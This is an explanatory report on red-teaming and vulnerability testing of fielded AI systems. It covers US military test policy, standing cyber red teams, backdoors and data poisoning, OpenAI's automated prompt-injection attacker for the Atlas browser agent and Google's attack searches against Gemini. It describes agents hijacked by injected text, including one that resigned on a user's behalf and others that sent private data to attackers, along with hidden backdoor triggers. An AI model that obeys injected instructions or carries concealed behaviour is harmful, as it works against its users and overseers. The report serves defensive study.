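# Red-teaming and vulnerability testing of fielded AI systems between formal test events

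## What formal test events leave untested

Red-teaming a fielded AI system means attacking it with its owner's permission, while people are using it, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The system includes the model, the surrounding software, the data feeds, the permissions and the people who operate it. Armies, hospitals, software companies and regulators generally test such systems hard before release, and many test again at scheduled points afterwards. Between these tests, the system keeps running while its model, its surroundings and its attackers all change. There is no settled method yet for testing during that interval, and the organisations that try it differ on basic matters such as who may attack the system and who must act on the findings.

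### What a pass certifies

A formal test event is a planned test with set criteria, whose result supports a decision to buy, approve, release or keep a system. The US military explicitly distinguishes developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the components and the assembled system meet technical specifications. In operational testing, representative users try to accomplish a mission with the system under realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional order for aircraft, in which a design that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing and one that passes is cleared for fielding.

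The pass supports a narrow claim, namely that one version met the criteria under the conditions that testers tried. Good programmes make those conditions hard. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, testers keep an independent dataset away from the developers and include examples unlike the training data, so that nobody can fit the model to the exam. (The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning.)

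A system can pass every trial in a formal test and still fail in use. A system with true failure rate p would pass N independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/N, so 1,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with about three failures per thousand uses. This bound also assumes that the trials came from the same mix of conditions as real use, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that mix.

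Machine learning widens the gap. Aircraft testers measure performance at chosen speeds and altitudes and interpolate between them. This works because aircraft mostly behave smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict where they don't, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that in many learned models a tiny change of input can flip the output, and there is usually no theory for predicting where. It advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and using red-teaming for the worst case, because failures can occur between the planned test points. Part of the gap therefore exists on the first day of service, and the rest comes from changes after the test.

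### Four changes after the test

A fielded model often changes after a formal test, sometimes by design. Makers of self-driving cars regularly retrain their models on data from the fleet, and the National Academies note that some selectively record moments when the software and the driver disagree. Training involves chance, so even the same data can produce different models on different runs, and the Department of Defense asks testers in its manual to plan for this. Compressing a model to fit smaller hardware can also alter its behaviour. A vendor that hosts the model may update it without the customer doing anything, so a hospital that tested the spring version could be using the autumn one.

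The inputs to a fielded model can change even when the model stays the same. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold even if it did well in a summer trial. Data can also change when dirt builds up on a sensor or the sensor's maker updates its software. People also find new uses for a system. A ministry might buy a writing assistant for press releases and find six months later that staff are using it to summarise contracts. Models cannot reliably recognise inputs that fall outside their training data, so the operator may get no warning.

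Formal tests also leave later changes in integration untested, meaning changes to what the system connects to and what it may do. An assistant might only be able to summarise email when testers examine it. If an administrator later lets it send email as well, an error that used to produce a bad summary can now send a confidential file to a stranger, even if the model is unchanged. Military systems also gain capabilities after they are fielded. According to the National Academies, Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis effort, added AI capabilities to an Air Force intelligence system already in service, outside the usual acquisition process.

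Finally, attackers learn, so a good score against last year's attacks is weak evidence of how a system will do against this year's, even if the system hasn't changed. Attackers can also study a fielded product in a way they can't study a laboratory prototype. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) reports that recent techniques can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000, and without any knowledge of its design. It also reports that Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 published defences they tested, using adaptive attacks, which are redesigned after studying the defence they have to beat.

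One counterargument comes from the National Academies, which found that the research literature mostly considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. That seems right for a closed military network, although the National Academies also notes that an attack built on an accessible model sometimes works on an inaccessible one. The finding is much less reassuring for a public chatbot that anyone can query repeatedly.

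### The main classes of attack

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it. The textbook example is a stop sign doctored so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign, but real evasion is often cruder. In a study cited by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. US prosecutors described a man who used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service.

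Prompt injection affects systems built on language models, which receive the operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one run of text and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the system may follow them against its user's wishes. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "prompt injection" more widely to include attacks that the user types in directly. An injected instruction can do little harm in a system with no tools, but a great deal in one that can access files and send email.

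Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Systems that learn in use are the easiest targets. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that updated itself from conversations on Twitter, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that ransomware family. NIST observes that in all these cases the attackers acted after release and relied on continuous updating.

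Most fielded systems keep the same parameters until the developer retrains them and issues a new version. This makes testing much easier, because testers can tie a result to a version number, and poisoned data can't affect the model until the next retraining. A system that learns during operation has no stable version to certify. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that regression tests (repeats of earlier tests after a change) for such a system must cover worst-case as well as average behaviour.

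Fixed parameters give only partial protection, and some fielded models are retrained after testing. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal running, and an attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during that period can teach the detector to ignore a later attack. Even a model with fixed parameters may consult documents that change daily. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an inspector can't detect a poisoned document store or a tampered tool description by checking the model file's digital fingerprint.

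A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers can plant one by poisoning the training data or by modifying the model. Early demonstrations used a small patch in the corner of an image, and later ones used physical objects such as sunglasses or earrings to fool face recognition. A good trigger is rare in normal use, since a common one would soon make users suspicious.

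### Why a backdoor can survive any finite test

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model picks a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain, so tests that sample ordinary inputs don't activate it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one backdoored model that lost less than 1% on MT-Bench, a standard chatbot benchmark, which would give a tester no reason to investigate.

Testers cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. Even if a tester knew that the trigger was a string of eight lowercase letters, there would be 26^8 candidates, about 209 billion, and trying each one once at a thousand tests a second would take more than six and a half years. In practice the tester does not know the trigger's form. It could be a date, a language, a tool permission, a sequence of several conversational turns or some combination of these, and part of it may not exist in the test environment.

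*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, that a classifier can have a backdoor that no tester can feasibly find by querying it. The construction uses a digital signature, a cryptographic tag that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. Roughly, the classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen answer. To find even one input on which it differs from the clean classifier, a tester would have to forge a signature. More queries don't help unless the tester can make enough of them to break the cryptography. For certain training algorithms, the paper also constructs a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data.

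These proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, apply to classifiers, and assume that the attacker carries out the training or at least controls its randomness. They don't show that someone who slips a few poisoned documents into a large dataset can create a backdoor that strong. Inspecting the model's internals may well catch weaker ones. However, most detectors that do this assume a particular form of trigger or require labelled examples of the bad behaviour, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). A scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026 needs neither. It recovers triggers by getting the model to leak poisoned examples, so it depends on the model having memorised them. The *Activation-matched Finetuning* paper reports only weak evidence of memorisation with its own trained backdoor.

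The National Academies call testing against all backdoor triggers intractable and instead emphasize making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring the system as it runs.

### Red teams, vulnerability tests and monitors

A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find weaknesses. Unlike a fixed test plan, a red team can use what it learns from each attempt to choose the next, so it can find failures that nobody thought to list. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. But a red team cannot show that a system is safe. If it finds nothing in two weeks, a different team, or the same team with more time or access, might still find a weakness.

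Vulnerability testing looks mostly for known kinds of weakness. Testers scan for software with published flaws, check configurations, and probe whether an outsider can get in. They can repeat much of this often and with little effort, and it finds problems such as an exposed login or a tool with broader permissions than its job requires. It will generally miss a failure peculiar to one model, such as a phrasing that makes an assistant drop its restrictions. It is still no less important than red-teaming, since the National Academies consider ordinary cyber access the most likely route to an AI component.

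Runtime monitoring compares the behaviour of the running system with preset limits. When the behaviour falls outside those limits, the monitor can raise an alarm, disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. Monitoring suits gradual problems, such as a dirty sensor, a change of season or poisoning that broadly lowers accuracy. It cannot reveal a weakness that nobody has used yet, and it will probably miss a backdoor that fires once and produces a plausible wrong answer. Testers can at least check the monitor by triggering a simulated backdoor and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

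Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue in *AI Red Teaming* that little of this is new. They treat AI red-teaming as part of AI testing and evaluation, which is in turn part of software testing. They point out that software behaved dangerously and erratically long before AI. In 1986 a software flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The flaw was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI needs new tools and benchmarks within the existing process, and that a parallel process would waste money.

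The National Academies write that the Air Force's established test process fails when applied to AI, but this conflicts less with Spring and Bawa's position than it seems to. The National Academies object to a fixed sequence of phases designed for aircraft, and they favour continuous testing and redeployment, which come from modern software practice. A weakness in Spring and Bawa's position is that a model's failure may have no line of code that anyone can correct, whereas a software flaw usually has some faulty code behind it, even if finding the code takes months. Spring and Bawa also define red-teaming narrowly, as third-party evaluation. NIST defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, often using adversarial methods, so its definition includes a developer who attacks its own product.

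### Three questions for any arrangement

The flaws a tester can find depend on the tester's access. An outsider who can only type queries may find a prompt injection but cannot inspect the model for a backdoor. The Department of Defense wants its operational testers to have the training data and the model's architecture and trained parameters, and it tells programmes to write that access into their contracts. Few outside researchers get nearly as much access.

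The calendar, a change to the system, or news of an attack elsewhere can trigger a test. If tests are yearly, anything an administrator switches on a week after one test goes untested until the next. Tests triggered only by system changes miss advances in attackers' methods while the system stays the same. The Department's manual requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for what will trigger testing after fielding, and it lists new sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat among the reasons to re-evaluate.

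A finding is a recorded weakness, with enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it and judge its severity. Someone must then take ownership of the problem, fix it, check that the fix has broken nothing else, and get it into the version that people use. One can estimate a given system's period of exposure, which includes both the wait for discovery and the wait for the fix to reach users. Weekly attacks by a red team therefore do limited good if the owner updates the system only once a year.

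## An independent red team for the US Air Force

The US Air Force asked the National Academies how to test AI and how an enemy might corrupt AI systems in the field. The recommendations of a National Academies committee, published in 2023, included a standing red team for AI. The committee modeled it on existing Pentagon red teams that attack the department's computer networks for months at a time. Those teams have found many weaknesses but have been understaffed for most of their history.

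### The proposal

In Recommendation 4-4, the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) calls for the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, to set up an activity for red-teaming AI systems and to test systems against the threats it uncovers. The department would also use the findings to direct its research spending. For a system already in use, testing against those threats is probably the most valuable part. If the red team shows that a certain kind of netting hides trucks from an image classifier, for example, testers can add netted trucks to the standard tests, and every later version of the classifier will have to recognize them.

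The committee wants the red team to be independent but also part of the test organisation, two aims that conflict somewhat. A team that answers to a system's developers has a reason to go easy on them, but a team outside the test organisation may find weaknesses that nobody ever turns into tests. The committee would put the team under a new "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have the money and authority to change how the whole department tests AI.

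The committee found that nobody below the Secretary and the two service chiefs had that authority. In 2022 the Air Force had given the commander of its 96th Operations Group a second job as chief of AI test and operations, but without comparable authority. To show that a single owner helps, the committee cited the good results the Air Force got after it followed earlier advice and put one general in charge of experimentation.

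The summary of the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) does not specify which organisation the champion should belong to. The choice would affect how independent the red team could be. The developmental test centre is part of Air Force Materiel Command, which also develops and buys the systems, while the operational test centre reports to the Air Force's chief of staff.

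The red team would imitate what a rival military can do now and might do later, and would assume that an attack could come at any stage of a system's life. The National Academies outline two scenarios for research. In one, the enemy stays outside the network and uses camouflage and concealment to corrupt a model's training or make it miss things. In the other, the enemy tries to break into the network and then attacks the model. Defenders would work on detecting and countering both. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably spares kept unused until a war so that nobody can study them beforehand.

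Recommendation 4-4 gives no headcount, budget or interval between attacks. The Pentagon's existing red teams are the best guide to those.

### Cyber red teams that stay for months

The committee's precedent comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing across the Pentagon and reports to Congress each year. The office has run a Cyber Assessment Program since fiscal year 2003. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023, the program pays for red teams to attack the combatant commands during major exercises. These commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as transport.

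A scheduled exercise gives attackers only a week or two. The officers in charge also seldom allow realistic damage, because a crashed network could ruin the rest of the training. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 warns that this leaves commanders and troops with a false sense of confidence.

"Persistent cyber operations" give the attackers much more time. In fiscal 2014, after a proposal from DOT&E, the leaders of Strategic, Cyber and Pacific Commands approved standing ground rules that let a red team operate all year. Such rules, often called rules of engagement, state in writing what testers may attack, when and how, and who can stop them.

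In the approach DOT&E describes, the command sets the objectives, and the red team works in designated parts of the network with targets based on intelligence about real adversaries. The team tries to get in without the defenders noticing. Once inside, it gains wider privileges, moves from machine to machine and chooses when to cause an effect. For an exercise, it can hand its access to the red team playing the enemy. One mission in 2023 lasted about six months, used three red teams in several theatres, and fed into exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command.

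In fiscal 2023 the outer defences worked at most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed. Defences against an attacker already inside were often lacking, and red teams that got in generally succeeded at the expense of the mission. DOT&E thinks a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any perimeter eventually. In an earlier annual report, it described red teams that penetrated defences, operated undetected and degraded missions. These results cover the whole programme, so they don't isolate what the extra months added. DOT&E argues that long operations reveal subtler and more pervasive weaknesses than short ones. That is plausible, but its 2023 report doesn't compare how many findings each produced.

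The red teams reported all vulnerabilities to the system owners and network defenders, and the office wrote a classified report on each assessment. According to DOT&E, commands almost always do better next time. This is encouraging, but DOT&E is judging its own programme, and outsiders can't check the classified reports.

Attacking a system in use can also disrupt the work it does. The nuclear command network lacks the capacity for operations and testing at once, so the programme is paying for a virtual copy of some of its older systems. For aircraft transponders, the office built tools that safely reproduce the effects of an attack in planes flying during exercises. An AI model would be easier to copy onto a test range than a nuclear command network, but testers would still have to reproduce its live data feeds, its permissions and the habits of its operators.

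### Too few attackers, and some closed doors

Skilled attackers have been harder to find than money. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* put the cost of the whole assessment programme at about 3% of what the Department spends each year on exercises. As early as fiscal 2015, DOT&E complained that private companies were hiring away red team members. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* later reported that demand for the teams had more than doubled. In fiscal 2021, the office supported long-running operations at six commands but called them more "part-time" than persistent because of a shortage of planners and operators.

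The programme reached seven commands in fiscal 2023 and aimed to offer every command a persistent operation each year. In the same report, DOT&E warned that red teams had lost many experienced operators over the previous several years, and that replacing them would take many years and a lot more money. An AI red team would need people who understand both network attacks and machine learning, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Volunteers could do part of the work, as clinicians did in a Pentagon pilot for military medicine, but they couldn't spend six months inside a classified network.

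Contracts can also keep a red team out. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E reported that the Department's contracts with cloud companies didn't allow independent security assessments of the companies' infrastructure, even where it held classified data. Two years later, the Department's main cloud contracts required such assessments, but limited access was still preventing them. The same problem could easily arise with a vendor-hosted AI model. The Air Force could attack its own side of the connection without learning whether an intruder could alter the model on the vendor's side.

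The precedent is for attacks on networks, and by fiscal 2023 the programme was only preparing to assess AI. According to DOT&E, the programme had developed some attacks on AI, held the first in a series of tabletop exercises and arranged a permanent test range. It was also working to obtain unfinished models on which the red teams could practise.

A finding about a model is also harder to prove than a network break-in. Gaining an administrator's privileges is proof that it can be done, but a red team that makes a classifier misread a vehicle has to show that the classifier wouldn't have misread it anyway. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary images and a red team gets three misreadings in 40 attempts. With no attack, 40 such images would produce three or more errors about a third of the time. The team needs more attempts, or matched pairs of images with and without the alteration,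 before anyone should act on its finding.

### Attacks that need access to the model

In Finding 5-1, the National Academies doubted that published attacks would be practical against protected systems. That doubt is also an argument against their own proposal. If it is justified, an AI red team might spend its time on attacks that no enemy could mount, and the Air Force would do better to hire more ordinary cyber red teams.

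Access to the model matters because an attacker with a copy of an image classifier can compute how each small change to a picture would shift the output, and keep adjusting the picture until the classifier gets it wrong. Without a copy, the attacker has to learn from the classifier's outputs, which an enemy normally can't see when the classifier is inside a military network.

One reply is that an attack built on an accessible model sometimes transfers to a protected one, probably because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. But the attacker gets little or no feedback. An army that paints its trucks in a pattern designed on its own computers may not find out whether the pattern works until combat begins, and it can't count on a second try. Transfer therefore only partly answers the objection, and how much it does so depends on how closely the Air Force's model resembles a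 public one.

Physical deception is a better reply because the attacker doesn't need the model, only control over part of what the sensor sees. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, so ordinary operational testing covers some of this. But a pattern that wouldn't fool a human analyst might still fool a classifier, and a test team that judges camouflage by eye wouldn't think to try it.

Deception can also affect the training data. If the Air Force retrains a model on images from operations, an enemy who puts decoys where aircraft will photograph them gains some influence over the next version. The National Academies acknowledge that keeping training data apart from operational networks protects the model but hinders the rapid updates from field data that the committee also wants.

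Ordinary protections cannot be relied on to keep attackers out. DOT&E considers it very likely that a persistent attacker will get through the perimeter, and in its own assessments it often found the defences beyond that point to be poor. The National Academies note that in 2023 the Department was applying its "zero trust" strategy, which requires every user and device to keep proving its identity, only to its office and enterprise systems. An attacker who has broken into a network may still not have the model, and one who does reach the server has simpler options, such as switching it off or falsifying its output. Tampering with the model makes most sense for an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed, because a classifier that misses one type of launcher and gets everything else right appears to be working normally.

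Finding 5-1 is best read as a warning against running the team by copying attacks from research papers and testing them on benchmark images with full access to the model. In Finding 5-2, the committee similarly calls benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks and says that defences trained on known attacks don't stop new ones. A red team could record exactly what access each attack needed. The system's owner could then fix weaknesses an enemy could exploit from a hillside before those that require a stolen copy of the model.

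The finding also carries less weight for an assistant that reads outside documents, since prompt injection doesn't require access to the model.

### Routes for an urgent fix

A red team's findings do little good unless the Air Force can change the fielded system quickly. Routine fixes can go into regular updates. For urgent fixes, the National Academies list existing procedures rather than designing a new one, and advise the Air Force to study the strengths and limits of each.

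In peacetime, an Air Force unit that wants an aircraft modified normally files a request, for instance on Form 1067, which then goes through review and approval. This gives everyone a say but seems too slow for a weakness that an enemy could exploit next week. The "urgent operational need" process is for capabilities that affect current or expected operations, and it seems better suited to adding a missing capability than to fixing a flaw in an existing one. Air Forces Cyber, the service's cyber command, has an incident response plan that can trigger changes to fielded systems, but such plans usually take effect after an incident, and a red team is meant to find weaknesses before one occurs.

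Electronic warfare is the closest match. A fighter's radar warning receiver compares incoming signals with a stored library of known radars, using features such as frequency and the spacing of pulses. If an enemy changes a radar's signals, the receiver may stay silent or name the wrong threat, even though nothing in the receiver has broken. US forces deal with this by reprogramming the equipment, and Air Force units can ask for an emergency update. US joint doctrine divides the work into four phases:

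1. **Determine the threat.** Intelligence analysts collect the unfamiliar signal and compare it with what they know of enemy equipment, to decide whether the enemy has really changed something.
2. **Determine the response.** Specialists work out which of their own systems the change affects and how badly. They then choose between new tactics, new software or data, and new hardware. New tactics can go out at once, so crews may get a warning to avoid an area long before the engineers have finished.
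3. **Create the change.** Engineers write the new data or software and test it, often by playing simulated signals to the real equipment in a laboratory.
4. **Implement the change.** The new version goes out to the units, which load it onto their aircraft and tell the crews what is different.

An AI version could follow the same basic steps. The red team or an operator reports that a model fails on a new kind of decoy, and analysts confirm the failure and list the systems that use the model. Operators then either get an immediate warning not to trust the model in those conditions or go back to an earlier version if it performs better, while the developers prepare a fix.

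The comparison is somewhat weaker in the third phase. Engineers can often correct a signal library by changing a few entries, and can trace which identifications the change affects. Retraining a model can change any of its answers, including those about vehicles unrelated to the decoy. Retraining also usually needs many labelled examples, while a library entry might need only a few good recordings. The National Academies therefore say that any urgent process for AI has to account for the data, the retraining and the extra testing. The Air Force should probably expect an AI fix to take longer than a library update, which makes the early warning to operators more important.

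Project Maven shows how a less formal process can work. The Maven team checked the data, tested each model, tried it in an integration laboratory and then tested it in flight. The models had no formal performance requirements. Instead, the team and the users agreed whether a model or an update was good enough compared with the tools the users already had. This is quick, and the people who bear the risk have a say. But users in such an arrangement mostly judge a model by its everyday performance, which tells them little about how it will perform under attack. A red team could test this before they agree to an update.

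Whoever owns an aircraft can also delay a fix to its AI. One speaker told the committee that a delay in flight testing had held up a planned rapid test of an AI capability. Another described a programme owner who set overly restrictive conditions on updating an AI capability. These cases strengthen the argument for a champion, because a red team that reports to a powerful official has someone who can argue with a programme owner. The committee doesn't say which of the two would prevail.

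### What the Department requires after fielding

Since 2023, the Department of Defense has brought its rules closer to the committee's position. Its December 2024 manual extends operational testing to systems already in use. Each programme needs a monitoring plan that identifies changes in a system's design or surroundings that may call for more testing. Test organisations must document unexpected behaviour in operation, enable timely detection of shifts in the data, and support runtime monitoring of the fielded system.

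Live fire testing traditionally checks whether a weapon can destroy its target and survive being shot at. The manual also extends it to attacks on AI. The tests must include evasion, data poisoning and extraction. The manual defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data.

The manual's strictest rules cover test data. Developers use training data to build a model and validation data to tune it, and they share a further test set with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent dataset to themselves, which can't share any examples with the other three. It draws on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, and allows for faulty inputs. The testers choose this data with a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints.

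The independent dataset also has to grow over time. This suits a fielded system well, because a fixed secret set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Each time developers see how an update scored, they learn a little about what is in the set, and after enough updates they may be unintentionally fitting the model to it. A red team would be an obvious source of new examples. However, the manual doesn't go as far as Recommendation 4-4. It leaves the triggers for testing to each programme manager, sets no interval between attacks and creates no standing team to carry them out.

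The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. (It nevertheless includes an instruction for testers to plan for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative AI.) The exclusion leaves out the systems most exposed to prompt injection. A headquarters could field an image classifier under detailed rules for monitoring and retesting, alongside a language-model assistant that the manual doesn't cover. The caution is understandable, since a written procedure that doesn't work could be worse than none.

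### Cuts to the test office

DOT&E issued the manual in December 2024. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office by more than half, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025 and had 45 positions in September, well below its earlier level.

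The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. One gap was in electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

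The office's list of weapons under oversight also shrank, with 90 of the 173 programmes on it in May 2025 coming off after Hegseth's order. Breaking Defense, citing the GAO, gives several reasons, including cancelled programmes, mergers and internal decisions that oversight was no longer needed. The figure of 90 therefore overstates the loss of oversight, since a cancelled weapon doesn't need a tester. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the office reviews and approves test documents for programmes on the list. An AI programme that continues after coming off the list must still monitor and retest its system, but no longer has to show the office its plans.

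The cyber red teams still exist, at least officially. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E describes the Cyber Assessment Program as continuing to work with Cyber Command. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E also says that the Department needs more trained red teams and more expertise in AI-based attack and defence. It plans to study which skills the recent workforce reductions have left in short supply.

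The manual itself may change. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals to suit a faster way of buying weapons. The office wants to combine developmental and operational testing and to use data from a system's early use in the field. The National Academies asked for much the same thing, arguing that AI testing has no clean break between the two. Combined testing could easily help a red team, because the team's findings would reach engineers sooner. It could also make the team less independent if the people who decide what to test also have a fielding date to meet.

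The Pentagon followed its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI with a manual on cyber testing in 2026. Its developmental test office, DTE&A, wants the results of government cyber tests to inform decisions about buying systems and accepting their risks, and the planning of later operational tests.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, comes closest to what the National Academies had in mind. Its SABER programme, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to build a model red team with the tools and skills to assess AI-enabled systems under battlefield conditions. That could provide much of what the cyber red teams lacked when they began preparing for AI in 2023. But DARPA's programmes are temporary by design, so another organisation would have to take over the team, pay its operators enough to keep them, and have the authority to get the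 flaws it finds fixed.

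## OpenAI's automated attacker for the ChatGPT Atlas browser

A company that trains its own model and runs the product built on it can fix flaws more easily than the Air Force, because the people who find them don't have to persuade a separate programme owner to act. OpenAI was in this position with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, which it launched in October 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025), published that December, describes how the company trained a second model to attack the agent, discovered a new class of attack and sent an update to every user.

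### What a browser agent lets an attacker reach

In agent mode, Atlas viewed web pages, clicked and typed in the user's own browser, often on sites where the user was logged in. Any web page, calendar invitation or forum post it read could contain a prompt injection. A successful injection could make Atlas do roughly what the user could do, such as forward private email, send money or delete cloud files.

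Ordinary browsers limit this kind of damage with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from interfering with another. An agent weakens that protection because it acts across sites on the user's behalf. Researchers at the security firm Zenity made this point about Atlas and its rivals, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that within hours of Atlas's release, demonstrations showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change how the browser behaved. Fortune (2025) described another demonstration that used the clipboard. OpenAI's security chief responded that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. He also pointed to a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites.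 Both modes limit what a successful injection can do, but they don't make the model better at recognising one.

### Training a model to attack

OpenAI trained its attacker by reinforcement learning, starting from one of its own frontier language models. The attacker is given a harmful goal, such as making the browser agent send an email or a bank payment, and drafts an injection meant to achieve it. A simulator runs a copy of the browser agent as if it had come across the draft during a normal task, then returns a full record of what the copy did, including its reasoning. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and can test and revise several times before committing to a final attack. Training makes the attacker more likely to use strategies that worked.

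The returned reasoning is valuable because attacks rarely succeed in long tasks. If an attack needs forty steps and fails, a result of "fail" gives the attacker little information. The full record shows whether the agent missed the injected text, noticed it and treated it as suspicious, or followed it for thirty steps and then lost track of the instructions. OpenAI doesn't show these records to outside users, so an outsider attacking the same agent has less to learn from.

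Attacking a simulated victim also avoids putting real users at risk, and OpenAI can run as many copies of the agent as its computers can handle. But the simulation has to resemble the live product, and OpenAI published no figure for how often attacks that worked in one also worked in the other.

### From a resignation letter to an update

OpenAI published one of the attacks it found. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox, and the email contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while working on this, took the instruction as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

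OpenAI says earlier automated red-teaming mostly got a model to print a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call, while its own attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore injected instructions and continue the user's task. It released one version produced by this adversarial training to all Atlas users. Engineers also used records of successful attacks to look for weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany each task, and the same update strengthened some of these safeguards. When OpenAI sees a real attack,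 it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

OpenAI did not report the success rate of attacks on the agent before or after the update, the number of attacks found, or the time from discovery to release. If the automated attacker found the new class of attacks after launch, the fix took at most about two months, and perhaps much less. Without a success rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the retrained agent resists the whole class or mainly the examples in its training data.

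OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". Fox News reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month.

### Google's measurements on Gemini

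Google had already published many of the missing kinds of figures for its own model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe automated attacks that Google DeepMind had been running on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The team found its first successful injections by hand, but manual testing soon couldn't keep up with new versions or handle the randomness in the model's answers.

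In the published tests, the user's conversation with Gemini includes a passport number, social security number or password reset token belonging to the user. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email or a meeting invitation, and the retrieved text contains the attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the private information to the attacker. A reply that merely mentions doing so doesn't count.

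The attacker doesn't know the private item or the earlier conversation, so a single text has to work in many conversations. If u is the user's request, d the private data and M(u, d, x) the model's output when the retrieved text contains x, the attacker wants the x that maximises the expected value of A(M(u, d, x), d), where A is 1 if the output sends d to the attacker in the right format and 0 otherwise. Since real users' data isn't available, the team built 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, optimised the attacks on some of them and measured success on 500 others.

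The main attacks came from three search methods. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP, which Shi and colleagues adapted from a published method for getting chatbots to break their rules, uses only Gemini's outputs and keeps the attempts that came closest to the desired function call. At least one of these methods succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.0. An attacker could produce a highly successful text against the Flash version for less than $10.

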